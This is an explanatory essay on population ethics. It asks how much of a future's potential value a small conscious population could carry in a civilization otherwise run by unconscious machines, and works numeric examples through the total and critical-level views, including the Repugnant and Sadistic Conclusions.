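# How small a conscious population could carry the value of an AI-run future

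## The scenario, the terms and a worked case

A conscious core is a small group of beings who have experiences, in a civilization otherwise run by machines that have none. The machines grow the food, do the science, keep the peace and perhaps settle other stars. If everyone who can enjoy or suffer would fit into one large city, how much of the future's potential value would such a civilization contain? This question belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with how many lives there should be and how good they should be. Philosophers have proposed several theories, which give very different answers.

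Nick Bostrom described the limiting case in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*: a society with intricate, intelligent structures and technology far beyond today's, in which nobody is conscious and nobody's welfare matters morally. Nobody benefits from its wealth, and Bostrom called it "a Disneyland with no children". A civilization with a conscious core has a few conscious members, and any value it has must come through them. The standard of comparison is the filled future, in which the same resources support as many conscious lives as they can.

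Some people would welcome part of this scenario. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, Hoel (2026) urges engineers to design networks to which no theory of consciousness could apply. Hoel argues that such machines would have no welfare of their own to pursue, so they would tend to become humanity's helpers rather than its successors, and "ultimate value" would rest with humans alone (a footnote adds animals). The argument applies equally to eight billion people and to eight thousand, and it leaves open whether anything important would be missing if there were only eight thousand.

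### Two assumptions

The scenario's first assumption is that the machines doing the work are unconscious, although *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes deep disagreement about how anyone could test for this. The assumption allows for other computers to be conscious, so the members of the core, or of a filled future, might be digital. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters for *Futures with Digital Minds* and found a median estimate of 90% that conscious computer systems are possible in principle, though they warn that their sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously.

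The second assumption is that only experience, or lives containing it, has final value, meaning value for its own sake. This allows for more than pleasure, since knowledge and friendship count if they make a conscious person's life better. A theorem that an unconscious machine proves counts only if it improves some conscious life. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), reject the assumption, arguing that a system can have satisfied desires, knowledge and achievements, and so a life that goes well or badly, without feeling anything. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, lists other dissenters: Peter Carruthers and Shelly Kagan, who hold that preferences without experience may be enough for moral status, and a minority, among them Paul Taylor, who extend moral standing to organisms with no mental life. If any of them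 is right about the machines, the civilization outside the core also has value, which must be assessed separately.

### Welfare and the ranking of populations

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists in the balance of pleasure over pain, the satisfaction of desires, or a list of goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. We can compare populations without settling that dispute, provided that welfare comes in amounts. In the survey *Population axiology*, Greaves states the usual requirement that ratios between differences in welfare must make sense. For instance, it must be meaningful to say that the step from a life at 5 to a life at 10 is as large as the step from 0 to 5. The numbers describe whole lives, so a life at 10 may contain a good deal of misery if it also contains enough good.

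Zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it, and where we set it can change which population has the higher total welfare. Suppose that ten people have welfare 10 each and thirty other people have welfare 3 each. The first group's total is 100 and the second's is 90. If we move zero five points lower on the scale, every life counts for 5 more and the totals become 150 and 240. The larger group now has the higher total, though nobody's life has changed. The first group still has the higher average (10 against 3 before the move, 15 against 8 after). For this reason, Greaves notes that ranking populations by their totals makes sense only relative to a choice of zero. Philosophers generally place zero at the point where life becomes "worth living", a phrase that itself needs some interpretation.

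Welfare capacity is the range from the worst to the best welfare that a being can have. It differs from the welfare the being actually gets, since someone capable of great joy may lead a dull life. A being that lives ten times as long as a human, or feels everything ten times as strongly, has a greater capacity for both good and bad welfare. The distinction matters for a core because its members need not resemble present-day humans.

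Mogensen describes an axiology as a theory of what is good and bad in itself and of which outcomes are better than others. A population axiology extends this to outcomes that differ in who exists and how many people there are. If the same number of people exist either way, total and average welfare always rank the outcomes identically, because the average is the total divided by a fixed number. If the number of people differs, the two rankings can differ. Such cases are common enough. Greaves mentions the decision to have another child and the question of how much to do to stop climate change from reducing the number of people the Earth can sustain.

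A ranking of outcomes does not by itself determine what anyone should do. A person may judge the filled future better than a core and still deny that anyone has a duty to bring it about, perhaps because filling it would violate someone's rights or require too much of the people who would do the work.

### Three meanings of "small"

A population can be small in the sense that few of its members are alive at any one time. A core of one million people, roughly one eight-thousandth of the number alive today, is small in this sense. Its size at a given moment would shape its politics, culture and exposure to accidents.

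Population axiology, however, counts everyone who ever lives. Greaves is explicit that the outcomes cover the whole history of the universe. If a group stays at a million people, each living for a hundred years, it adds up to ten trillion people over a billion years. That is a thousand times more than a population of ten billion that lives for a single century and leaves no descendants, even though the second population has ten thousand times as many people alive at once.

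Resource use is a third measure, and it can differ from the other two. A million people who live roughly as humans do now would need a small fraction of one planet, while a million minds that each run on a star's worth of computing hardware would need a million stars. The core's share of resources also depends on what the activity around it is for. Machines that mine an asteroid belt to build palaces for the core are using those resources on the core's behalf, but machines that mine it to make more machines may not be.

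So calling a core "small" means little unless we know which measure is meant. An objection to having few people alive at once may not count against a core that lasts for a billion years, and an objection to unused resources may not count against one that uses them all.

### The worked case

The worked case compares two futures, CORE and FILLED. In CORE, one million conscious people are alive at any time. Each lives for 100 years, and the population lasts for a billion years, which makes ten million successive generations and 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives. In FILLED, 10²³ people are alive at any time. Bostrom calculated this figure in *Astronomical Waste* from the number of stars in our galactic supercluster. With the same lifespans and duration, FILLED contains 10³⁰ lives.

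| | Past humans | CORE | FILLED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious people alive at a time | varied | 10⁶ | 10²³ |
| Length of each life | varied | 100 years | 100 years |
| Duration | about 200,000 years | 10⁹ years | 10⁹ years |
| Lives in all | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 10¹³ | 10³⁰ |
| Welfare of each life | 5 | 10 | 10 |

FILLED contains 10¹⁷ times as many lives as CORE. If a life takes the same resources to support in either future, the core uses one part in 10¹⁷ of the resources that FILLED uses, and the rest run unconscious machines or lie idle. CORE is therefore small by all three measures compared with FILLED, but large compared with human history. With about 10,000 births a year, the core would take some 12 million years, a little over one per cent of its span, to exceed the number of humans born so far. FILLED, with 10²¹ births a year, would do so in about four thousandths of a second.

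A total of 10³⁰ matches at least one serious attempt at a forecast. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, put the expected number of future lives at around 10³⁰, most of them digital, and at around 10²⁸ on very pessimistic assumptions about settling space. FILLED supposes that 10³⁰ people will actually live, whereas Newberry's figure is an average over many possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

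The often-repeated count of past humans is uncertain. It comes from the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, which estimates about 117 billion births up to 2022 and projects 118.8 billion by 2035, so 1.2 × 10¹¹ is still the right rounding in 2026. The bureau multiplies an assumed population for each period of history by an assumed birth rate. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* applied two simpler methods to an older set of the same demographers' data and got about 93 billion from one and more than 140 billion from the other.

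*How many people have ever lived?* (Random Lives, 2026) gives a lower estimate of 66 billion, with a plausible range of 55 to 82 billion. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about life expectancy at birth. The Bureau assumes it was only about 10 years for most of human history, which requires around 80 births a year for every 1,000 people. Random Lives uses 24 years for farming populations, hence about 42 births per 1,000, and reports finding no documented population that sustained a life expectancy as low as the Bureau's. That is a strong objection, and the true number may well be nearer 66 billion. The dispute matters little for a comparison with CORE, because the core's lives outnumber past ones by about 85 to 1 on the higher count and about 150 to 1 on the lower.

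Past humans belong to what philosophers call the background population, the beings whose lives are the same whichever future comes about. Animals belong to it too, in far greater numbers, but the basic case leaves them out. Philosophers disagree about whether the background population should affect the choice between CORE and FILLED.

The welfare figures are stipulations, meant only to represent past lives as worth living on the whole and future lives as twice as good. Nobody has measured the welfare of a Bronze Age farmer, and some readers will think a figure of 5 is generous, since perhaps half of all children in earlier centuries died before the age of five. CORE and FILLED both use 10 so that, to begin with, the two futures differ only in how many people live in them. An enhanced core, whose members each have far more than 10, is a different case.

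On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains a greater sum of welfare, so the question is what share of FILLED's sum the core's ten trillion lives can supply. On the critical-level view, a new life adds only the amount by which its welfare exceeds a fixed positive level, so we need to know whether a life at 10 exceeds that level and by how much. On the average view, an outcome is better if welfare per life is higher, so the question is whether the core falls short of FILLED at all. On a bounded view, added good lives contribute less and less, so we need to know how close the first 10¹³ of them come to the ceiling. On a suffering-focused view, preventing suffering takes priority over creating happiness, so the questions are how much suffering each future contains and whether the good in it can ever make up for that.

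## The total view, on which every good life adds value

The total view values an outcome by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. For a population of N people with welfare levels w₁, w₂ and so on, and an average of Q, the formula is:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N = N × Q

On the total view, a life with welfare 10 adds ten units of value whenever it occurs and however many other people there are, while a life with welfare below zero subtracts value. Creating a new person with welfare 10 is exactly as good as raising an existing person's welfare by 10. CORE therefore has a value of 10¹³ × 10 = 10¹⁴, and FILLED has 10³⁰ × 10 = 10³¹.

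### The case for adding up

The argument usually starts from impartiality. Bostrom calls a way of valuing outcomes aggregative if a person's welfare counts no less when many other happy people exist. Someone born in the core's last century enjoys life as much as someone born in its first, and on the total view their welfare counts equally.

Impartiality alone does not favour the total view over the average view, because both treat everyone alike. The total view also needs the claim that creating someone with a good life makes the world better. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) supports this claim with the Modal Pareto Principle: if every being who would exist in either of two worlds would rationally prefer the first out of self-interest, then the first is better. Suppose a couple have a child whose welfare will be at 10, and the birth also makes everyone else slightly happier. The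 existing people gain and the child is glad to be alive, so it is hard to see who could complain.

Jan Narveson rejected the claim, saying in a slogan Greaves quotes that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". John Broome found a problem with this neutrality. We might create the same person at wellbeing level 5 or at level 100. If each addition leaves the world exactly as good as before, the two resulting worlds must be equally good, yet the one with the person at level 100 is plainly better. Defenders of neutrality can reply that a world with the extra person and a world without are incomparable. They then have to explain why the same isn't true of so many other pairs of worlds, including some where one looks obviously better.

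A third consideration is that people whom a choice does not affect seem irrelevant to it. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) calls a theory that respects this idea separable. Suppose we could bring about either population X or population Y, and population Z exists either way. A theory is separable if X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known illustration, which is that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. If a theory is not separable, the happiness of the ancient Egyptians may be relevant to that choice. The total view is separable. In the worked case, past humans add 6 × 10¹¹ to both futures, so they do not affect the comparison.

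Other theories are also separable. Tarsney and Thomas write the general additive form as a sum of f(w), where f turns each person's welfare into a contribution to the world's value. The total view sets f(w) equal to w. Prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for the worse off, uses a function that rises ever more slowly as welfare increases. In the worked case, everyone in CORE and FILLED has welfare 10, so each life contributes f(10). As long as f(10) is positive, the ratio of the two sums equals the ratio of the numbers of lives under either view.

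*Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) also gives a more formal argument for adding up. It derives an additive utilitarian rule for populations of different sizes from weak principles about risk, together with other axioms. Its principle about individual prospects applies only to lives that are certain to exist, so it doesn't require comparing living with never having lived.

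Tarsney and Thomas list Francis Hutcheson, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick as arguable early supporters of the total view, and James Hudson, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, Peter Singer and Johan Gustafsson as recent ones. Sidgwick was the most explicit of the early group. In a passage quoted in the online textbook chapter *Population Ethics*, he held that a population should grow beyond the size that maximizes average happiness, up to the size that maximizes total happiness. John Q's *Utilitarianism* (2026), part of a critique of pro-natalism, argues that the tradition went wrong with Sidgwick.

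### Bostrom's two estimates

FILLED takes its population from the more cautious of two calculations Bostrom made in 2003. Both start from the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If an average star can sustain 10¹⁰ biological humans, a little more than the Earth's present population, the supercluster can hold 10²³ humans at a time.

The other calculation replaces biological humans with simulated ones. Bostrom used a published estimate that a planet-sized computer, built with advanced nanotechnology and powered by a star, could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ or fewer, and simulating convincing surroundings adds little to that. Each computer could then run 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ minds, and computers at 10¹³ stars could run 10³⁸. If each mind runs for a century, a digital version of FILLED would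 contain 10⁴⁵ lives over the worked case's ten million centuries.

Any of these inputs could be badly wrong, and the digital estimate also assumes that the simulations would be conscious. Bostrom set aside a larger figure, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, because it required a civilization to make productive use of all the entropy now being lost. His argument required only that the numbers be huge, and the same is true of the comparison with the core. If the digital estimate were a million times too high, the core's share of the digital future would still be only one part in 10²⁶, up from one part in 10³².

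Tarsney and Thomas also report Bostrom's 2013 estimates for an entire star-settling civilization: at least 10³² century-long human lives, or 10⁵² simulated lives of similar subjective length. The table shows CORE's share of each future if every life has welfare 10.

| Comparison future | Lives in all | CORE's share of its value |
|---|---|---|
| FILLED, biological | 10³⁰ | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| FILLED, digital | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁻³² |
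| Bostrom's 2013 estimate, biological | 10³² | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Bostrom's 2013 estimate, digital | 10⁵² | 10⁻³⁹ |

### What the ratio means for the core

On the total view, a civilization with a conscious core realises almost none of the value that its resources could support. Bostrom points out that the same conclusion follows even if welfare includes meaningful relationships, noble character and the appreciation of beauty, as long as we add it up across people.

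The core has only a small share of FILLED's value, but in the worked case its total of 10¹⁴ is still more than 160 times the welfare of all past humans. On the total view, the core is far better than extinction, and the existence of a better option does not make the lives in the core any worse. Whether the shortfall should be called waste is a separate question.

Improvements to the core also count in full. Its value doubles to 2 × 10¹⁴ if its population grows to two million, if it lasts for two billion years, or if everyone's welfare rises to 20. Adding ten trillion good lives to FILLED would produce the same gain of 10¹⁴, though that gain would be negligible relative to FILLED's total value. A total utilitarian who can affect only the core therefore has as much reason to help its members as if FILLED had never been possible.

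The total view treats a temporary core differently from a permanent one. If a civilization keeps its conscious population at a million for ten million years and then fills the supercluster for the remaining 990 million, it loses about one per cent of FILLED's value. Bostrom used similar arithmetic to argue that safety matters more than speed, because reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a small population may be a sensible choice on the total view if it keeps open the option of growing, but permanently ruling out growth would lose nearly all of the potential value.

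### Larger futures and risky bets

Some writers have considered far larger futures than FILLED. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make a similar comparison in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay about how much of the future's potential value humanity is likely to achieve. They set the value of extinction at 0 and that of a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. On linear views, the greatest achievable value grows in proportion to the resources available. The total view is linear if a civilization can keep repeating its best use of resources. We could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies. On such a view, if an ideal society filled our own galaxy and went no further, its value would be about 1/20,000,000,000 of the best feasible future's, provided that the other galaxies would not otherwise be put to extremely good use.

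Moorhouse and MacAskill count about 10²² stars in the affectable universe, a billion times as many as Bostrom counted in the Virgo Supercluster. If every star could support the same welfare, even FILLED would reach only about a billionth of the value of the best feasible future, and CORE about 10⁻²⁶.

Using all the stars would not be enough either. The essay argues that the best uses of resources probably produce far more value than nearly all other uses of the same resources, so a universe full of free and happy people might fall well short. *Totalism Animals and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2024) makes a related argument that species differ in how efficiently they convert resources into welfare, so maximizing total welfare would mean making the population of the most efficient species as large as possible. That species might not be ours. A core of humans might then differ from a filled future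 in the kind of being it contains as well as in number, and changing the kind of being in the core could perhaps close some of the gap in value.

The essay defines amounts of value using gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of the second. So saying that CORE has 10⁻¹⁷ of FILLED's value means that a guarantee of CORE is exactly as good as a 10⁻¹⁷ chance of FILLED, with extinction otherwise. Anyone offered a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of FILLED instead should give up CORE's guaranteed billion years of good lives to take it.

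Many people will find this fanatical. The essay gives a milder example, in which linear views rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above the certainty of a solar system where a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives. This is a serious objection to linear views as a guide to action, but it does not quite refute the total view, which ranks outcomes and can rank gambles only when combined with a rule such as maximising expected value. Someone could agree that FILLED is 10¹⁷ times as good as CORE in total welfare and still refuse the bet, but they would need another rule for choosing under risk.

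### The Repugnant Conclusion

The most famous objection to the total view is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, which doesn't involve gambles. In 1984 he observed that, on the total view, for any population of at least ten billion people who all have excellent lives, we can imagine a much larger one that would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives "barely worth living". The core contains ten trillion people over its history, well above Parfit's minimum of ten billion.

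Suppose that a life barely worth living has welfare 0.01. CORE's total is 10¹⁴, so any population of more than 10¹⁶ such lives is better. Raising welfare in the core only increases the number of such lives needed to exceed its total. If the core's members had welfare 1,000 each, their total would be 10¹⁶, but a future with as many lives as FILLED, each at 0.01, would have a total of 10²⁸. The core's members would need welfare of 10¹⁵ each to match that.

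A large population can have a higher total than CORE even if some of its members live in torment. If ten trillion people are in torment at −100 each and 10¹⁸ people have drab lives at 0.01 each, the torment contributes −10¹⁵ and the drab lives contribute 10¹⁶. The total is 9 × 10¹⁵, which is 90 times CORE's. Gustaf Arrhenius named this kind of result the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

Lives in CORE and FILLED are equally good, so the choice between them is not a case of the Repugnant Conclusion. A reader who rejects the conclusion may still think that FILLED is vastly better. The objection applies when someone proposes to replace an excellent core with a huge and dreary population. Even then, the total view does not always favour the dreary population when resources are limited. *Population Ethics* stresses that how best to increase total welfare in practice is an empirical question. A total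 utilitarian would prefer to use FILLED's resources for lives at 0.01 only if each one needed less than a thousandth of the resources that a life at 10 needs.

### Accepting the conclusion

Several philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion and have an argument for it that does not assume the total view. Huemer's version compares three worlds. World A contains one million people at a welfare level of 100. World A+ contains the same people at 101, plus 99 million others at 1. World Z contains the same 100 million people as A+, all at 3.

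A+ seems better than A, since everyone in A gains and the newcomers have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it has a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality. If "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A. The same argument applies to CORE. The first step raises its members from 10 to 10.1 and adds 10¹⁸ people at 0.01, and the second puts everyone at 0.02.

Opponents most often reject the move from A to A+. Huemer replies that A+ is an improvement whether or not we count the newcomers' interests, since the original people gain in any case. That seems right when comparing only A and A+, but someone who holds Narveson's position can still deny that Z is better than A, because Z is worse for the original million and, on that position, better for nobody. Huemer answers that this breaks transitivity, and that someone who prefers A to Z, Z to A+ and A+ to A would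 pay a little for each swap and end up where they began. The argument is troublesome because I find it hard to give up any of its three premises.

Defenders also try to explain why the conclusion looks so bad. Huemer suggests that we tend to ask which world we would rather live in, which ignores how many people get to live at all. We also cannot picture large numbers, and we underestimate how small quantities add up. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if we could fold it in half fifty times, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. These points apply especially to the core, because ten trillion lives and 10³⁰ lives feel much the same when we try to imagine them.

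Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, adds that the details of the example affect our reaction. Suppose that in one history ten billion very happy people use up all available resources in the near future, and in another billions of billions live modest but worthwhile lives over millions of years. The second history no longer looks clearly worse. In another example, the happy population is ten billion contented blue whales, and the larger one is humans whose joys slightly outweigh their sorrows. Tännsjö doubts that anyone would find it repugnant to prefer the humans. A critic could answer that we prefer them because human lives contain better kinds of good, which would be a reason to doubt that a single sum captures what matters. Tännsjö also concedes that explaining away an intuition against Z does not give us an intuition for it, so the positive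 case has to come from arguments like Huemer's.

Theorists have another reason to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Several impossibility theorems each show that no population axiology can satisfy all of a certain set of attractive conditions. Greaves notes that every set includes avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion or a close relative, so a theorist who accepts it escapes all the theorems. Rejecting it may require giving up less than this suggests. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) argues that a ranking can keep the standard axioms of population economics while avoiding both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion, on which adding some miserable lives can be better than adding a larger number of good ones.

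Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, argue that the Repugnant Conclusion should not count against the total view because rival views imply it too. Discussions usually compare two populations on their own, whereas real choices add people to a base population that exists anyway. Suppose the base is 10¹⁵ people with welfare of −10. If we add the core's ten trillion lives at 10, average welfare rises only to about −9.8. If we add 10¹⁸ lives at 0.01 instead, it rises to zero. So even the average view, which many people adopt to escape the Repugnant Conclusion, implies that adding the far larger number of barely good lives is better.

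Budolfson and Spears report a proof that such cases arise for a wide family of theories, including total, average, critical-level and variable-value utilitarianism. In these theories, if we keep adding lives at one level of wellbeing, that level eventually dominates the evaluation of the whole population. So for any fixed number of excellent lives, there is some base population to which adding enough mediocre lives would be better. Both authors also signed *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues), a statement by 29 researchers who hold that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of population ethics.

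The proof requires only that some base population produces the repugnant result, so a defender of the average view can reasonably reply that the actual base may not. In the worked case, the base is 1.2 × 10¹¹ past humans at welfare 5. Adding the core raises average welfare to about 9.9, while adding 10³⁰ lives at 0.01 lowers it to about 0.01, so the average view still prefers the core.

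## The critical-level view, on which a life must clear a threshold

The critical-level view adds up lives as the total view does, but first subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level c, from each one. For N people with average welfare Q, the formula is:

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (w_N − c) = N × (Q − c)

A life above c makes the outcome better, a life below c makes it worse, and a life at c does not change its value. If c is zero, this is the total view. Defenders set c above zero, so a life can be worth living for the person who has it and still lower the value of the outcome. With c = 2, a life at 10 adds 8 and a life at 1 subtracts 1. A life at 0.01 subtracts 1.99, so no number of such lives could be better than CORE. The view therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

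### The case for a threshold

Blackorby and Donaldson derived this family of views from axioms in *Social criteria for evaluating population change* (1984). Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson defend it in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (2001) with an example adapted from Parfit. A single parent has a disabled child whose lifetime welfare will be 0 without extra resources. If the parent spends the resources on this child, the parent will have welfare 6 and the child 5. If the parent instead has a second child and spends the resources on that child, the parent and second child will each have 6 and the disabled child 0. The totals are 11 and 12, so the total view favours having the second child, which many people find wrong. Any critical level above 1 reverses the ranking. With c = 2, the values are 7 and 6.

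John Broome (2005) shares Narveson's intuition of neutrality, but a person is better off at level 100 than at level 5, so adding that person can leave the outcome exactly as good as before at no more than one level. Broome calls this threshold the neutral level for existence and, as Bykvist (2007) explains, sets it at a positive value, above a life that is constantly neutral for the person living it.

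### What separability leaves

Like the total view, the critical-level view is separable, so past humans again cancel out, adding 3.6 × 10¹¹ to both futures when c = 2. Blackorby and colleagues call separability "existence independence". They imagine a group of humans who leave Earth and settle near a distant star, after which neither population can affect the other. It would be strange if the colonists had to know how many people lived on Earth, and how well, before they could rank their own options. Separability is also practical, because reliable information about the long dead is very hard to get.

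Separability turns out to leave few theories standing. Blackorby and colleagues combine it with four basic axioms:

- Strong Pareto: if the same people exist in two outcomes, and the first is better for someone and worse for nobody, the first is better.
- Continuity: with a fixed population, trade-offs between people involve no sudden jumps.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which particular people have which levels of welfare.
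- Existence of critical levels: for every population, there is some level at which an extra person would leave the outcome exactly as good.

Suppose c is the critical level for one population. Adding a person at c leaves the value unchanged and affects nobody who is already there. By separability, this holds whoever else exists, so c is the critical level for every population. We can therefore compare two populations of different sizes by adding people at c to the smaller one until the numbers match. The axioms require us to compare populations of equal size by their sums of f(w), where f is an increasing function. Since each added person contributes f(c), this is equivalent to comparing the original populations by their sums of f(w) − f(c). If we also assume that a gain of a given size counts equally whoever receives it, we get the simple formula above.

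The total view is the critical-level view with c = 0, so we cannot use the theorem to choose between it and a positive threshold. In *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995) derived critical-level principles from a related axiom, that the welfare of the dead does not affect the ranking.

Someone who thinks that ancient Egyptians are irrelevant to our choices need not accept separability in full, which is the theorem's main premise. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, mention a view that penalizes inequality between people who trade with each other or belong to the same political community. On that view, whether creating a child is good can depend on the welfare of the child's future neighbours, which is not absurd in the way that depending on the welfare of ancient Egyptians would be.

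### The worked case with a critical level of 2

The table compares the total view with a critical-level view that sets c at 2. Its last three rows change the quality or length of the lives.

| Future | Lives | Welfare of each | Value on the total view | Value with c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 10¹³ | 10 | 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹³ |
| FILLED | 10³⁰ | 10 | 10³¹ | 8 × 10³⁰ |
| FILLED with modest lives | 10³⁰ | 1 | 10³⁰ | −10³⁰ |
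| Enhanced core | 10¹³ | 10¹⁸ | 10³¹ | almost 10³¹ |
| FILLED with one-year lives | 10³² | 0.1 | 10³¹ | −1.9 × 10³² |

If everyone has welfare 10 and c is below 10, CORE still has only 10⁻¹⁷ of FILLED's value, because the critical-level view subtracts c from the welfare of every life. If c were 12, both futures would have negative value, and CORE would be better because it contains fewer lives.

If lives in FILLED have welfare 1, however, FILLED is worth −10³⁰, far worse than either CORE or extinction, which is worth zero. Raising their welfare to 2.01 would reverse this ranking, because FILLED would then be worth 10²⁸, more than a hundred trillion times CORE's value. With populations this unequal, CORE beats FILLED only if the lives in FILLED are at or below the threshold, or above it by less than about one part in 10¹⁶.

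On the critical-level view, for any population, however good, there is a better one that is much larger and whose members' lives are only just above the critical level. Greaves calls this the Weak Repugnant Conclusion. It may be easy to accept if the critical level already represents a fairly good life.

### Why the view favours concentration

We can also write the value of a population as its total welfare minus cN, so for a given total, fewer lives are better. FILLED and the enhanced core both have total welfare of 10³¹, but cN is 2 × 10³⁰ for FILLED and only 2 × 10¹³ for the enhanced core. The enhanced core is therefore worth about 25 per cent more, if a single life can have welfare of 10¹⁸. The advantage grows as c approaches the welfare of an ordinary life. With c = 5, the enhanced core would be worth twice as much as FILLED, and with c = 9, ten times as much.

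The critical-level view also gives more weight than the total view to quality of life within a core. On the total view, raising CORE's population by 10 per cent is as good as raising everyone's welfare by 10 per cent. With c = 2, the extra people add 8 × 10¹² in value, while the extra welfare adds 10¹³. Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, finds a similar shift when comparing a lower risk of extinction with higher average welfare. Suppose that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of extinction this century and, if it survives, will have 10¹⁶ future members with average welfare 10. The total view prefers lowering the risk to 9.9 per cent over raising average welfare to 10.01. A critical level of 4 reverses that preference.

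On this view, a tiny core would not necessarily be best if we could choose how to divide the resources. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, consider a fixed stock of resources shared equally, and note that the best population is smaller when the critical level is higher. Suppose a person with x units of resources has welfare √x − 1. On the total view, it is best to give each person 4 units, for welfare of 1. With a critical level of 2, the best share is 36 units, for welfare of 5, and the population is a ninth as large.

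Under either value of c, though, doubling the resources doubles the best population size. Blackorby and colleagues show that this holds for critical-level views in general when everyone converts resources into welfare in the same way. A civilization that settles a billion times as many stars should then have a billion times as many people. A population of fixed size would be best only if its members could keep turning larger and larger shares of resources into welfare with little decline in returns.

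### A charge per life or per year

The preference for fewer lives depends on subtracting c once per life. According to a review of Broome's *Weighing Lives* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Broome does this by adding up a person's welfare over time and then subtracting the neutral level from the lifetime sum.

Suppose that the same million people lived through CORE's whole billion years, instead of being replaced every century. If each year were as good as before, total welfare would still be 10¹⁴, but there would be only 10⁶ lives. The charge would fall from 2 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10⁶, and CORE's value would rise by 25 per cent. If we instead charged 0.02 per year of life, or 2 per century, both versions would be worth 8 × 10¹³, because each contains 10¹⁵ years of life.

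The enhanced core's advantage over FILLED disappears in the same way if its members reach 10¹⁸ by experiencing 10¹⁷ times as many years, as fast digital minds might, and we apply the threshold to each year they experience. If they reach 10¹⁸ because each year is 10¹⁷ times better, the advantage remains, since the number of years is still small.

Subtracting the critical level from each year's welfare means that a year with welfare 0.01 is good for the person who lives it but reduces the value of the outcome by 0.01. Other things being equal, it would be better if that person died painlessly before the year began. Blackorby and colleagues use lifetime welfare partly for this reason, warning that principles applied one period at a time may recommend killing people whose lives are worth living.

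Subtracting the threshold once per life avoids that result but penalizes short lives heavily. At CORE's rate of 0.1 a year, a life takes twenty years to reach the threshold of 2. If FILLED's experiences belonged to people who each lived for one year, there would be 10³² lives worth 0.1 each before the subtraction, and the future's value would fall from 8 × 10³⁰ to −1.9 × 10³² without any loss of happiness. Forethought's essay on the best achievable futures points out that a world of happy digital beings, each run for one task and then shut down, might therefore have negative value on a critical-level view.

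The value of such a world depends on when one life ends and another begins. Thornley tests this with a machine that replaces parts of a man called Emile with parts copied from the design for someone else. Its settings run from 0, which changes nothing, to 1,000, which replaces all of him. Emile has welfare 5 before entering, and whoever comes out has welfare 4. With a critical level of 4, the outcome is worth 5 if one life continues and 1 if a second life has begun. If identity is all or nothing, there must be some setting at which replacing a few more cells reduces the value from 5 to 1.

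Defenders can phase in the subtraction gradually as the settings rise, but minds that split in two raise another problem. Thornley argues that if the view makes a subtraction for each new branch, enough happy minds that keep splitting can be worse than any population of awful lives. If it does not, a vast number of branches barely worth living can be better than any population of wonderful lives, which is a form of the Repugnant Conclusion. This problem would be a practical one for a core of digital minds that could copy themselves.

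### The Sadistic Conclusion

Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, raises the best-known objection to a positive threshold. Such a threshold implies the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones. With a threshold of c = 2, adding ten trillion people at welfare −10 lowers total value by 1.2 × 10¹⁴. Adding a quadrillion people at welfare 1 lowers it by 10¹⁵, so on this view it is better to add the ten trillion people with bad lives.

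Arrhenius also states a stronger version: for any population in which everyone has a bad life, there is a worse one in which everyone has a good life. A core of ten trillion people in torment at −100 would be worth about −10¹⁵, which is better than FILLED with lives at 1. The core would still be better than FILLED if the torment were a trillion times as intense.

Blackorby and colleagues accept the conclusion and offer two replies. The first is to break the comparison into steps. On the critical-level view, raising everyone in a miserable population to a level between zero and c is an improvement. Each person then added at that level is a small loss, and enough small losses outweigh the improvement. Anyone who already agrees that such additions are bad should expect this result. But the reply will not persuade someone who doubts that adding a happy person can be bad.

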